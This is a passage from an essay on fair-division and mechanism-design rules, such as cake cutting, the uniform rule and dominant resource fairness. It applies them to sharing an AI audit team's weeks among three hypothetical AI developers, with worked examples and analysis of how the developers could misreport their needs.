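If the team stays together, sᵢ(x) is either 0 or 1 at every moment. A rule that ignores the reports can then give the hours a developer most needs to its rival, as with the fixed half-weeks described earlier. That can't happen when two auditors are at every company at every moment. Bu and colleagues likewise note that equal division is truthful and fair when claimants share a set of fixed, uniform items.

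Unequal entitlements are easy to add. A team of eight could send four people to Alder and two each to Birch and Cedar, for 60, 30 and 30 points.

The drawback is that the operator ignores developers' preferences. Selfridge-Conway gave honest developers 62.2, 46.7 and 44.4 points, so all three do worse under an equal split, and Alder loses more than a third of its points. They could recover some of this loss by trading. If Alder lends Cedar its two auditors for weeks 9–12 and borrows Cedar's for weeks 1–3, Alder rises to 53.3 points and Cedar to 43.3. Bargaining gives them a reason to bluff, but either can refuse a trade, so neither has to accept less than the 40 points it gets from the equal split.

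The more serious problem is that two people may be too few. If an audit needs a full team to find anything, none of the three developers gets a useful audit from the equal split. Some jobs need only one or two people, such as METR's one-person test of Anthropic's monitoring system. The equal split also avoids changeovers, since each auditor has to learn only one company's systems. But all three companies have to keep staff available and access open for a whole quarter.

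### Asking only which weeks are usable

If the team has to stay together, the operator can ask a simpler question. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2013), in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting*, study claimants who can use some parts of the cake and not others, and who value all the usable parts equally. Suppose Alder can use weeks 1–4, Birch weeks 1–6 and Cedar all 12. Their rule works as follows:

1. For every possible group of developers, the operator adds up the time that at least one member can use and divides it by the number of members.
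2. The group with the lowest average goes first. Its members share all of that time equally, and each gets only weeks it can use.
3. The operator removes those developers and their weeks, and repeats the process with the rest.

Alder alone has an average of 4 weeks, Birch 6 and Cedar 12. Alder and Birch together can use six weeks, an average of 3. Either of them paired with Cedar averages 6, and all three together average 4. Alder and Birch go first because their average as a pair is the lowest, and the operator can give Alder weeks 0–3 and Birch weeks 3–6. Cedar gets the remaining six weeks.

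Going first protects the developers that compete for the scarcest time. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest-average group can always share its time in this way, and that the resulting division is envy-free and Pareto-optimal. If developers receive only weeks they can use, no division gives the worst-off developer more than three weeks.

Alder can't improve on three usable weeks by claiming a different window:

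| Window Alder claims | Weeks Alder gets | Usable weeks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1–4 (true) | 3 | 3 |
| 1–6 | 3 | at most 3 |
| 1–8 | 4 | at most 2 |
| 1–12 | 4 | at most 2 |

A narrower window leaves Alder with less to share. A wider window can get Alder a fourth week, but Birch then gets four weeks too, all from weeks 1–6, leaving Alder at most two of those six.

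The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose k developers go first and share D weeks, so each gets D/k. For one of them to gain, its lie must raise the amount that members receive to some a greater than D/k. The other k − 1 members told the truth, so they take at least a each out of the same D weeks. What remains for the liar is at most:

D − (k − 1)a < D/k

A developer outside the group can't gain by misstating its preferred weeks to join it. If Cedar claimed to want only weeks 1–6, all three developers would share those six weeks and Cedar would get two weeks instead of six. Developers can't gain by lying together either. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) credits this result to Aziz and Ye, along with a proof that the rule always picks the division with the largest product of the claimants' values.

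The proof requires the operator to leave unclaimed weeks unallocated. Suppose the pool contains only Alder, which can use weeks 1–2, and Birch, which can use weeks 1–7. If both are honest, Alder gets two weeks and Birch gets five. Now suppose the operator also shares out the unclaimed weeks and gives Birch the earlier half. Birch can then claim that it can use only weeks 1–2. It gets one of those, plus weeks 3–7 as its half of the unclaimed time, for six usable weeks.

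Bei and colleagues give a procedure that allocates all the time when every window starts in week 1. It puts the developers in a fixed order and gives them adjacent stretches of equal length, as long as possible without any stretch leaving its owner's window. A developer whose stretch reaches the end of its window drops out, and the others divide the remaining time in the same way. In the order Alder, Birch, Cedar, each stretch is three weeks long and Cedar then gets the rest, so the developers receive single blocks of 3, 3 and 6 weeks. In the order Cedar, Birch, Alder, Alder's stretch comes last and has to end by position 4, so each stretch is only 1⅓ weeks long. Alder ends up with 1⅓ weeks, Birch with 2⅓ and Cedar with 8⅓. Both results are envy-free, but Alder gets more than twice as much time in the first order as in the second. The operator should therefore draw lots for the order before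 it collects the windows.

However, windows don't show how much a developer values each week. By the developers' original tables, the division 0–3, 3–6 and 6–12 is worth 60 points to Alder, 35 to Birch and 60 to Cedar. Birch falls short of its fair share and envies Alder, whose weeks it values at 45. Birch also has a reason to lie, because its usable weeks aren't equally good. If it claimed weeks 1–8, each developer would get four weeks, and Birch's would be weeks 5–8, worth 40 points. The rule therefore works best when windows reflect hard limits, such as the weeks when a model exists and staff are free. An operator can partly check these limits.

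Even under a truthful rule, a developer might hide a preferred week because it reveals a launch date. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) notes that claimants may withhold preferences even from a truthful procedure if it reveals those preferences to others, and presents what it describes as likely the first private protocol for cake cutting.

### When every developer prefers earlier weeks

Bu and colleagues give a truthful, envy-free rule for points that never rise, which suits all three developers' tables. The rule keeps the team together and hands out every week. The developers take turns in an order that the operator fixes beforehand. On its turn, a developer divides the remaining time into stretches wherever its points change. The first developer takes the last third of each stretch, the second takes the last half of each of its own stretches, and the third takes everything left.

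When the order is Cedar, Birch, Alder, Cedar takes 8–12 for 40 points because its points never change. Birch's points change at 4, so it takes 2–4 and 6–8 for 50 points. Alder gets 0–2 and 4–6, also for 50 points. The team makes five visits in total.

Each developer takes the least attractive end of every stretch, so those who come later don't envy it. The developer loses nothing, because its points are constant within each stretch. If it hides a change, two stretches merge and its share moves to later, less valuable weeks. If Birch had hidden the change at 4, it would have received 4–8, worth only 40 points. Inventing extra changes doesn't affect a developer's total.

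The order matters here too. If Alder goes first and Cedar last, the developers get 40, 43.3 and 40 points, and the calendar splits into eight stretches. But every developer gets exactly four weeks whatever the order. As with other divisions that fix each developer's number of weeks, the rule therefore works even if a developer would rather have no audit.

### Drawing lots for equal bundles

Random choices let the operator accept any table. Mossel and Tamuz (2010), in *Truthful Fair Division*, propose that it build n bundles that every claimant values equally, and then draw lots for them. Suppose a bundle contains a weeks from weeks 1–4, b from weeks 5–8 and c from weeks 9–12. For Alder, Birch and Cedar to value it at 40 each:

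20a + 5b + 5c = 40

15a + 10b + 5c = 40

10a + 10b + 10c = 40

The only solution is 1⅓ weeks from each block. The operator can join some of the pieces across block boundaries, which leaves seven stints:

- 0–1⅓ and 6⅔–9⅓
- 1⅓–2⅔, 5⅓–6⅔ and 9⅓–10⅔
- 2⅔–5⅓ and 10⅔–12

An honest developer gets 40 points from any of these bundles, so the draw carries no risk for it. A dishonest one can't raise its average. It gets each bundle with a probability of one third, so if the bundles are B₁, B₂ and B₃, its expected value is:

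(Vᵢ(B₁) + Vᵢ(B₂) + Vᵢ(B₃))/3 = Vᵢ(C)/3 = 40

A false report can change how the weeks are bundled, but not the bundles' total value to the developer. Suppose Alder claims that all weeks are equally good. The operator might then combine weeks 1–2 with 11–12 and weeks 3–4 with 9–10, and make weeks 5–8 the third bundle. Alder's true values for these bundles are 50, 50 and 20, so it would still get 40 points on average, but a truthful report would have guaranteed it 40.

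A cautious developer would therefore tell the truth. But Alder might lie because the false report reduces the number of stints from seven to five, a benefit not included in its points. The model doesn't account for changeovers, so "truthful on average" applies only to the value of the weeks themselves.

Jerzy Neyman proved in the 1940s that equal bundles exist for any number of claimants. Mossel and Tamuz illustrate the problem with an old puzzle about a Nile village that wants to divide its land so that residents' shares are equal in value however high the river floods. Neyman's proof doesn't show how to find the bundles, but weekly tables make this easy. Chen and colleagues independently discovered the same lottery and also cover points that rise or fall steadily. For three developers, the operator cuts such a stretch into six equal parts and pairs the first with the last, the second with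 the fifth and the third with the fourth. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) notes that random rules can be truthful on average and also give an envy-free result in every draw.

### A proposal that everyone can reject

The bundles never give an honest developer more than 40 points. Mossel and Tamuz improve on this by having the operator draw a complete division at random before it reads the reports. If the reports show that every claimant would get more than 1/n of its total, the operator uses that division. Otherwise it uses the equal bundles.

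Lying can change only whether the operator accepts the proposal. A developer that would get 45 points from the proposal loses 5 by pretending to be dissatisfied, and one that would get 30 loses 10 by pretending to be satisfied.

But random proposals are rarely good. An operator that cuts only at the ends of weeks and gives each developer one stretch can divide the time in 330 ways. Only one gives Alder, Birch and Cedar more than 40 points each. In that division, Alder gets weeks 1–3 (worth 60 points), Birch gets weeks 4–7 (45) and Cedar gets weeks 8–12 (50). If all 330 are equally likely, Alder gains about 0.06 points on average.

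However, the proof only requires that the proposal not depend on the reports. The proposal doesn't have to be random, so the operator could publish a draft calendar based on what it already knows, such as when models are due and how long earlier audits took. If every developer votes for the draft, it takes effect. If anyone objects, the operator splits the staff equally, so the fallback needs no lottery. Voting honestly is then each developer's best choice, whatever the others do, and nobody can end up below 40 points.

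No such rule can find every improvement. Mossel and Tamuz prove that a truthful rule that makes no random choices can't give everyone exactly 1/n when all tables are the same and more than 1/n whenever they differ. Suppose all three developers submit Cedar's table and Alder gets weeks 1–4. If Alder really wanted only those weeks, a truthful rule would have to give it all of them, since it could get them by submitting Cedar's table. The remaining weeks would be worth exactly 80 points to Birch and to Cedar, so they couldn't both get more than 40.

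A draft calendar can be wrong, in which case everyone gets 40. It also moves some of the temptation to lie to an earlier stage, because a developer that knows how the operator prepares the draft may announce a false release date. The operator should rely on facts that are hard to fake and not base next quarter's draft on this quarter's votes.

### Withholding part of each share

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, start from the division that maximises the product of the claimants' values, then take away just enough that no claimant gains by lying. In the example, the starting division gives Alder 0–3.11, Birch 3.11–7.33 and Cedar 7.33–12, worth 62.2, 46.7 and 46.7 points. Switching to any other division would change the three developers' values by percentages that add up to zero or less. Cole and colleagues call a division with this property "proportionally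 fair", which is a stronger condition than being proportional.

Maximising the product of the developers' points doesn't by itself stop them from gaining by misstating their preferred weeks. The operator therefore calculates how much each developer's presence lowers the product of the others' points, and cuts that developer's share by the same proportion. If Alder stayed away, Birch and Cedar would get 70 points each, a product of 4,900. With Alder there, they get 46.7 each, a product of about 2,178. Alder therefore keeps 2,178/4,900 of its share, or 44%.

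| Developer | Points before withholding | Others' product with it present | Others' product without it | Fraction kept | Points after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 62.2 | 2,178 | 4,900 | 0.444 | 27.7 |
| Birch | 46.7 | 2,904 | 6,400 | 0.454 | 21.2 |
| Cedar | 46.7 | 2,904 | 4,800 | 0.605 | 28.2 |

To see why lying fails, write A for the division with everyone present and B for the one without developer i. What developer i finally gets is worth:

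Vᵢ(Aᵢ) × (product of the others' Vⱼ(Aⱼ)) / (product of the others' Vⱼ(Bⱼ))

Developer i can't affect the bottom of this fraction, because B is calculated without its report. The top is the product of all the developers' true values, which the operator already maximises if i reports honestly, so a lie can't increase it. This result holds only if the operator withholds time evenly, for instance by sending Alder 44% of the staff for its whole stretch. It would no longer hold if the operator dropped only Alder's least valuable days.

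For these three developers, about 5.9 of the 12 team-weeks go unused. The division is still envy-free, but each developer gets far less than its fair share, the 40 points it would have from an equal split. Cole and colleagues prove that their rule guarantees every claimant at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its value in the product-maximising division, and that no truthful rule can guarantee more than half.

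Withholding does better than an equal split when developers want different weeks. If Alder could use only weeks 1–4, Birch only weeks 5–8 and Cedar only weeks 9–12, no developer's presence would reduce the value the others could get, so each would keep its entire share. That share would be worth 120 points, compared with 40 from an equal split. But the operator must choose the rule before it sees the tables, because otherwise developers could lie in them to influence the choice.

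Cole and colleagues compare withheld resources to a payment that nobody collects. An audit operator could still use the withheld weeks for other work, as long as it doesn't sell or return them to the developers in the pool. They also offer a rule for cases where many claimants want a few items, such as the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The rule's guarantee depends on how strongly claimants compete for each item. If the calendar is divided into three four-week blocks, the rule guarantees the developers 64% of their product-maximising values, or 40, 30 and 30 points, so it is no better here than splitting the staff.

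### Making lies risky instead of useless

An operator that wants one undivided team and single visits has to accept a rule that is not fully truthful. Bu and colleagues' weaker standard, risk-averse truthfulness, requires only that any lie that could help a developer could also leave it worse off than telling the truth. Their stricter version requires that such a lie could leave the developer with less than its fair share.

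The single form described earlier, on which developers write where they would reach 40 and 80 points, is one of their rules. It meets the stricter standard if every developer values every moment. Suppose Alder, whose honest marks are 2 and 4, raises its first mark. At 2.6 it gets 52 points, as it did with the moving knife. At 2.7, half a working day later, its mark comes after Birch's mark of 2⅔. Birch then takes 0–2⅔, and Alder gets only 2⅔–4, the time up to its own second mark. That is worth 26.7 points to Alder, a third less than its fair share.

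If some developers have weeks they can't use, Bu and colleagues change the form so that each developer's stretch starts at its own earlier mark. Alder then gets 0–2, Birch 2⅔–6 and Cedar 8–12, for exactly 40 points each. The 2⅔ weeks between these stretches stay unallocated.

Another of their rules produces bundles like the lottery's without a draw. The operator cuts every stretch between reported dates of change into thirds and rotates the developers' order from one stretch to the next. Each honest developer gets 40 points, spread over several visits. Alder can hide the change at 4, but it doesn't know which third of the merged stretch it will get, because that depends on how many dates its rivals report.

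Under the test in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, a lie is obvious if its best case beats the best case of honesty, or its worst case beats the worst case of honesty. A rule passes if no useful lie is obvious. The idea is that people find extreme cases easier to work out than averages. The paper's main example is "leftmost leaves", a written form of the moving knife. In each round, every remaining developer marks the end of an opening stretch that it values at an equal share of what is left. The developer with the earliest mark takes its stretch and leaves. With three developers, this works like Even-Paz and gives the same 40, 45 and 65 points.

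The leftmost-leaves procedure passes the test because no participant learns the others' marks before giving its own, but the paper shows that a slight change to the questions makes it fail. The paper also suggests that passing the test partly explains why people in experiments manipulated this procedure less often than other procedures.

The two approaches disagree about several procedures:

| Procedure | Useful lies can backfire | Useful lies can cost a fair share | No useful lie is obvious |
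|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving knife | No | No | Only with sealed reports |
| Even-Paz | Yes* | No | Yes |
| Leftmost leaves | Yes* | No | Yes |
| Single form | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Single form with gaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rotated thirds | Yes | Yes | No |

*If every developer values every moment.

Rotated thirds fail the last test because an honest report always earns 40 points, while a false one might earn 80. If Alder is first in the order and nobody reports a change, it gets weeks 1–4. A cautious company would ignore that possibility, but an optimistic one might not. The single form is the only procedure in the table that passes all three tests.

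This rule protects less well once developers learn about each other. Suppose Alder knows Birch's marks, 2⅔ and 6, but not Cedar's. Alder can gain, without risking a loss, by writing 2 and 5.9 instead of its true marks, 2 and 4. If Cedar's first mark comes after 2, Alder still gets 0–2. If Cedar's first mark comes earlier, Cedar leaves first and Alder's stretch runs to 5.9 instead of 4, which is worth an extra 9.5 points to Alder.

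*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) measures this weakness by counting how many rivals' reports a claimant must know before it can lie safely. For rotated thirds with n claimants, the number is n − 1, so Alder would have to know both Birch's and Cedar's reports. It is not known whether any proportional rule that gives each claimant a single stretch can require knowing even two rivals' reports, which is another reason to keep marks secret from one round to the next.

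### Choosing among the rules

If a third of the team can do useful work on its own, the draft calendar with an equal split as its fallback is the best choice. No developer can gain by misstating its preferred weeks, every developer's fair share is protected, and the operator can use its own knowledge of the field. If the team has to stay together, the single form is better because it gives each developer one visit and makes lying risky for anyone without good information. The usable-weeks rule is a good alternative when developers' limits are easy to verify. In the table, "visits" counts the separate stretches of time across all three developers.

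| Rule | Points for Alder, Birch, Cedar | Fairness | Truthfulness | Waste | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of staff | 40, 40, 40 | Envy-free | Full | No idle time, but ignores preferences | 3, each by a third of the team |
| Draft calendar, equal split as fallback | 60, 45, 50 with a good draft | Proportional | Full | Depends on the draft | 3 |
| Usable weeks | 60, 35, 60 | Envy-free if usable weeks are equally good | Full on the same condition | Unclaimed weeks stay idle | 3 here, sometimes more |
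| Turns for falling tables | 50, 50, 40 in the best order shown | Envy-free | Full if points never rise | No idle time | 5 to 8 in the orders shown |
| Equal bundles by lot | 40, 40, 40 | Envy-free | On average | No idle time, but little use of preferences | 7 |
| Product with withholding | 27.7, 21.2, 28.2 | Envy-free, not proportional | Full | 5.9 idle team-weeks | 3, each by part of the team |
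| Single form | 40, 50, 60 | Proportional | Useful lies are risky | No idle time | 3 |
| Rotated thirds | 40, 40, 40 | Envy-free | Useful lies are risky | No idle time, but little use of preferences | 7 |

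## When developers state only how much time they need

A company that gives auditors access all year may not care which weeks they come, so the operator can ask only how much audit time the company needs. That amount is easier to state than a table of points and doesn't reveal a launch date, but it is also easy to exaggerate.

Suppose the pool has 12 team-weeks, and Alder now needs any 2 of them, Birch any 5 and Cedar any 9. The needs add up to 16, so at least one developer has to accept less than it needs.

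### Debts and stated needs

When a bankrupt company owes its creditors more than it has left, a court has to divide what remains among them. O'Neill began the formal study of such claims problems in 1982, and Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, surveys the work that followed. Each claimant i has a claim cᵢ on an endowment E that is too small to meet every claim. A rule hands out all of E and gives each claimant something between zero and its claim. Four rules are central:

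- The claims-proportional rule, which Thomson traces to Aristotle, multiplies every claim by the same factor, E divided by the sum of the claims.
- Constrained equal awards, from Maimonides in the 12th century, gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than its claim.
- Constrained equal losses, also from Maimonides, makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody's award falls below zero.
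- The Talmud rule, which Aumann and Maschler proposed in 1985, applies equal awards to half of each claim. If there is enough to cover all the halves, it applies equal losses to the other halves.

The table shows the weeks that Alder, Birch and Cedar get, in that order, both when all three are honest and when Birch claims 10 weeks instead of 5.

| Rule | All honest | Birch claims 10 |
|---|---|---|
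| Claims-proportional | 1.5, 3.75, 6.75 | 1.14, 5.71, 5.14 |
| Constrained equal awards | 2, 5, 5 | 2, 5, 5 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0.67, 3.67, 7.67 | 0, 6.5, 5.5 |
| Talmud | 1, 3.5, 7.5 | 1, 6, 5 |

Under three of the four rules, Birch gets more time than it needs by doubling its claim, and most of its gain comes out of Cedar's share. A smaller lie would be enough to meet Birch's need. Under the claims-proportional rule, Birch gets exactly 5 weeks by claiming 7.86.

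A court can use such rules because creditors have to prove their debts, but an operator has no contract that shows how many weeks of auditing Birch needs. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) notes that truthfulness has received little attention in bankruptcy problems, since it seems to contradict their most basic property, that higher claims receive higher shares.

Stated needs also differ from debts in a way that helps the operator. A developer whose audit takes two weeks has no use for four, whereas a creditor always wants more money. If Alder were a creditor owed 2 and could pass the debt off as 4, constrained equal awards would give it 4, and it would be better off.

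### One cap for everyone

When claims are ideal amounts instead of debts, constrained equal awards goes by the name of the uniform rule. If developer i states the amount pᵢ, it gets:

min(pᵢ, λ), where the cap λ is set so that the awards add up to the pool

The operator finds the cap by starting from an equal share of 4 weeks. Alder wants only 2 weeks, so it gets 2 and leaves 10 for Birch and Cedar. That raises the cap to 5 weeks, which covers Birch's need exactly and leaves Cedar 4 weeks short.

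No developer can gain by misstating how much time it needs. Developers like Alder and Birch already get all they need. A developer that gets less than it needs, like Cedar, receives the cap. Claiming more would not raise the cap, and claiming less than the cap would reduce its time. An honest developer gets either its full need or at least an equal share of the pool. No developer envies another, because any developer with less time than another has all it asked for.

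The rule also covers surpluses. In the model in *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences* (Thomson, 2014), the operator must hand out everything, so when there is too much, a common floor replaces the cap. With 20 weeks in the pool, the three developers would get 5.5, 5.5 and 9. An audit operator doesn't have to hand out everything, so it can give them 2, 5 and 9 weeks and use the other four elsewhere.

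### Why there is no other rule

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that the uniform rule is the only rule that is efficient (Pareto-optimal), truthful and anonymous when claimants have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if each claimant has an ideal amount and likes an award less the further it falls below or rises above that amount. A rule is anonymous if awards depend on what claimants report and not on who they are. The theorem also holds with envy-freeness in place of anonymity.

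Suppose two developers, Birch and Cedar, share 12 weeks of audit time and can send the team home once they have had enough. If both claim all 12 weeks, an anonymous rule has to give them 6 each. Suppose instead that Birch needs only 8, while Cedar still claims 12. Birch could get 6 by claiming 12, so a truthful rule must give it at least 6 when it claims 8. The rule can't give it more than 6 either, because Birch would then claim 8 even if it needed all 12. If Birch needs only 4, it could still meet that need by claiming 12, so a truthful rule must give it at least 4 when it claims 4, and an efficient rule gives Cedar the other 8. Repeating these steps for Cedar's claim produces the uniform rule's division whenever the two needs add up to at least 12.

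Requiring less than full truthfulness adds few alternatives to the uniform rule. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) requires only that no lie be obviously profitable. The uniform rule is still the only one that meets this requirement, is efficient and consistent, and gives an equal share to anyone whose ideal is an equal share. Under a consistent rule, if some claimants leave with their awards, the others receive the same amounts as before when the rule divides what remains.

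An operator that prefers the claims-proportional rule may end up with the uniform division anyway. Thomson reports a theorem about a version of that rule which limits every claim to the size of the pool and treats surpluses slightly differently. If claimants know each other's needs and all choose their best claims, the only possible result is the uniform rule's division for their true needs. In the example, Alder would claim 4.8 weeks and get 2, and the other two would each claim 12 and get 5.

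That is a poor reason to keep the claims-proportional rule. The claims would total 28.8 weeks when the developers need 16, so the operator couldn't use them to decide how many auditors to hire. Developers that claim honestly while others exaggerate also lose time. If Alder claimed the 2 weeks it needs and the other two developers each claimed 12, Alder would get 0.92 weeks.

### When everyone wants as much as possible

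If every developer wants at least four weeks, the cap is four weeks and the uniform rule splits the time equally, however much more they claim. The rule can't do better without giving up truthfulness, because giving more time for larger claims would reward exaggeration. It is therefore worth having only when some developers want less than an equal share. That seems likely for now, since METR's jobs range from a 10-day look at one model to a team of six inside a company. It will be less likely if several developers ask for a permanent team.

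An operator can give developers unequal entitlements and set each developer's cap in proportion to its entitlement. If Cedar is entitled to half the pool and the others to a quarter each, Alder still gets its 2 weeks, Birch gets 3.33 and Cedar 6.67. The same argument shows that lying doesn't help, though the rule is no longer anonymous.

Single-peaked preferences are a more doubtful assumption. Cedar's nine-week audit may produce nothing until it is complete, in which case the uniform rule gives Cedar five useless weeks. Giving Cedar all nine would leave three for the other two developers, and Birch could then say that its own audit was also all or nothing. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) proves that when claimants may have preferences of any shape, no rule can be efficient and truthful while giving everyone something at least as good as an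 equal share. The operator's best option is to break long audits into stages that each produce a usable result, so that five weeks are worth more than four.

### What users of shared computers did

Inflated demands are best documented in computer clusters, where many users share processors and memory. Schedulers there often use the uniform rule, called "max-min fairness" in that setting. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, slides for a talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues on sharing clusters, describes two cases of users who gamed other arrangements.

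A cloud provider set separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of large data-processing jobs. Some users found the map quota low and ran their map work in the reduce slots. A search company provided dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Users ran loops that did nothing except make the machines look busy.

The slides don't name the companies or say how many users did this, and they use the cases to promote a rule that resists lying. The first group disguised one kind of work as another and the second faked evidence of need, so neither simply asked for too much. Both tricks would work in an audit pool. A developer might describe a full audit as a quick check if the quota for quick checks was less crowded. If the operator gave more time to companies that kept their auditors busy, a developer could fill the auditors' days with unnecessary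 interviews and documents.

Ghodsi and colleagues also give an example in which a scheduler is designed to use as much of a cluster as possible. Two users run identical jobs that each need one processor and two gigabytes of memory, on a cluster with 100 processors and 100 gigabytes. Memory runs out first, and half of the processors stay idle. If one user falsely claims to need two processors per job, the scheduler favours that user, whose jobs now seem to use the cluster more fully. An operator that judges itself by how fully it uses its staff would be vulnerable to the same lie.

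### Several resources at once

Besides auditors' hours, an audit may need specialists in biology or cybersecurity and computing power to run tests, and developers need these in different proportions. Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness for such cases. A developer's dominant resource is the one for which its audit needs the largest fraction of the total supply. The operator gives every developer an equal fraction of the total supply of its dominant resource, and makes that fraction as large as supplies allow.

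Suppose the pool contains 1,000 auditor hours, 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and 50 specialist days. Each developer wants as many rounds of testing as it can get, and the table shows what one round takes.

| | Auditor hours | GPU-hours | Specialist days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, one round | 25 (2.5%) | 500 (5%) | 0.5 (1%) |
| Birch, one round | 50 (5%) | 100 (1%) | 0.5 (1%) |
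| Cedar, one round | 25 (2.5%) | 100 (1%) | 2.5 (5%) |
| Alder's allotment | 250 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Birch's allotment | 500 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Cedar's allotment | 250 | 1,000 | 25 |

Alder's dominant resource is computing power, Birch's is auditor hours and Cedar's is specialist days. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula for the common share x. Write dᵢᵣ for the fraction of resource r that developer i's round takes, divided by the fraction it takes of i's dominant resource. Then:

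x = 1 / (the largest value, over all resources r, of d₁ᵣ + d₂ᵣ + … + dₙᵣ)

For auditor hours the sum is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, and for each other resource it is 1.4. The larger sum limits x to one half, so each developer gets half of its dominant resource, enough for ten rounds. The auditor hours run out, while 3,000 GPU-hours and 15 specialist days are left over. If the operator had split each resource equally among the three developers, each could have run only 6⅔ rounds.

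Suppose Alder claims that a round takes 50 auditor hours instead of 25. The auditor hours now run out after eight rounds for each developer. Alder gets 400 auditor hours, more than before, but its 4,000 GPU-hours are enough for only eight rounds, so it can't use the extra auditor hours.

Dominant resource fairness is truthful, envy-free and Pareto-optimal, and everyone does at least as well as with an equal split of each resource. Parkes and colleagues extend it to claimants with different weights and to claimants who don't need every resource, and show that even a group can't gain by lying together. Another method gives each developer an equal share of everything and lets them trade at market prices. This often leaves less unused, but it isn't truthful. In Ghodsi and colleagues' example, a user who overstates the memory needed for each job ends up with more memory and more processors.

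The guarantees assume that work can stop at any point and that needs stay the same, and either assumption may not hold for audits. Parkes and colleagues prove that if developers can use only complete rounds, no truthful and Pareto-optimal rule can ensure that everyone does at least as well as with an equal split. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) points out that the usual guarantees cover only static demands. An audit that uncovers a problem will need more of everything.

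If a developer's needs don't come in fixed proportions, the operator can apply the uniform rule to each resource separately. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) shows that this gives developers no reason to lie but isn't efficient. Two developers who both want more than half of the hours and more than half of the computing power get half of each, even if both would gain by trading hours for computing power. However, any rule that was better for some developers and worse for none would give developers a reason to lie.

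### One developer with two names

A weakness of the uniform rule is that a developer can gain audit time by splitting its claim between companies. Suppose Cedar registers a subsidiary and the two companies claim 4.5 weeks each. There are now four claimants, and the cap falls to 3.33 weeks. Alder still gets 2 weeks, but Birch drops from 5 to 3.33, and Cedar's two companies together get 6.67 instead of 5. Under the claims-proportional rule, Cedar would get 6.75 weeks in total with or without the subsidiary.

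O'Neill proved that, given a few basic conditions such as treating equal claimants alike, the claims-proportional rule is the only one under which nobody gains by splitting a claim or merging several. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different family of rules. Constrained equal losses deters splitting, but it rewards exaggeration even more than the claims-proportional rule does in the example. Sprumont's theorem and the case of Cedar's subsidiary together show that no efficient and anonymous rule can resist both inflated amounts and false names, so the operator has to prevent one of them by other means.

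False names should be much easier to prevent than inflated amounts, because there are few frontier AI developers and company registers show who owns them. False names are a serious threat on open computer networks, where anyone can create accounts, and *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) proves that no procedure for cutting a cake can be both efficient and immune to them. The operator should treat companies under common ownership as one claimant. It should also combine claims that concern the same model, because otherwise a cloud company that sells access to Cedar's model could ask for an audit of it on Cedar's behalf.

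Separate companies can also work together. The uniform rule is safe against groups that only misstate their needs, but Thomson notes that it isn't if they can also transfer their awards. If Alder claims 4 weeks instead of 2, all three developers get 4. Alder can then pass its two spare weeks to Cedar, which ends up with 6 instead of 5, at Birch's expense. The operator should therefore ban transfers.

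### Checking a claim against evidence

How much checking the operator needs to do depends on the rule. Under the claims-proportional rule, every claim affects every developer's share. Starting from honest claims, Birch gains about half a week for each extra week it requests, so the operator would have to examine all the claims closely. Under the uniform rule, Cedar gets 5 weeks whether it needs 9 or 6, so its exact claim doesn't matter. The operator needs to check the claims it can meet in full. If Alder asked for 4 weeks just to be safe, Birch and Cedar would lose a week each. Alder gains nothing from the extra time, but it may not lose much either, unless it has to provide staff for every week it books.

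Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that the operator of a computer cluster can measure what users consume instead of asking them. Audit time can be measured only after the audit, and it depends partly on the auditors. But auditors usually know better than the developer how long a job takes, so whoever allocates audit time should ask developers for a list of jobs and convert it into weeks. Suppose a test of a company's internal monitoring takes three weeks and an evaluation of a new model takes two. Birch, which needs 5 weeks, would then list one of each. To claim 10, it would have to say that it had a second monitoring system and a second new model.

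The operator can check such statements. A training run for a large model leaves records of when it started and how much computing power it used, and a release schedule shows whether the company means to launch the model this quarter. Neither is conclusive, because companies abandon models after training them, release dates slip, and a developer could present one model as two by releasing it in two versions. Still, inventing a whole model is much harder than doubling a request for audit time. If the evidence is good enough, claims become more like debts, and the operator could reasonably choose the claims-proportional rule because it gives more time to companies with more to audit.

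Claims that are too low are harder to deal with. Under the uniform rule, a developer can safely state how much auditing it wants, but that may be less than the public needs. If Alder asks for nothing, it gets nothing, and its rivals welcome the extra time.

A regulator could respond by setting a minimum for everyone. If each developer must host the team for at least three weeks, Alder gets 3 weeks, and Birch and Cedar get 4.5 each. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, studies limits like this one that apply equally to all claimants. Chen's rule starts from an equal split and moves each claimant towards its ideal amount, keeping the movements as equal as the limits allow. With two to six claimants, it is the only efficient and truthful rule that treats everyone alike. For larger groups, the result also requires that a claimant's share depends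 on its ideal amount and not on how it compares amounts above the ideal with amounts below it.

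## Dividing again each quarter: whole-week slots, late models and point budgets

The rules so far divide a single quarter's audit time among developers that all apply at the start and have models ready to test. A real pool would run every quarter. Its team would work in whole weeks, some models would arrive late, and unbooked urgent jobs would come up. Running every quarter also lets the operator penalize a developer later for exaggerating now.

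### Picking whole weeks in turn

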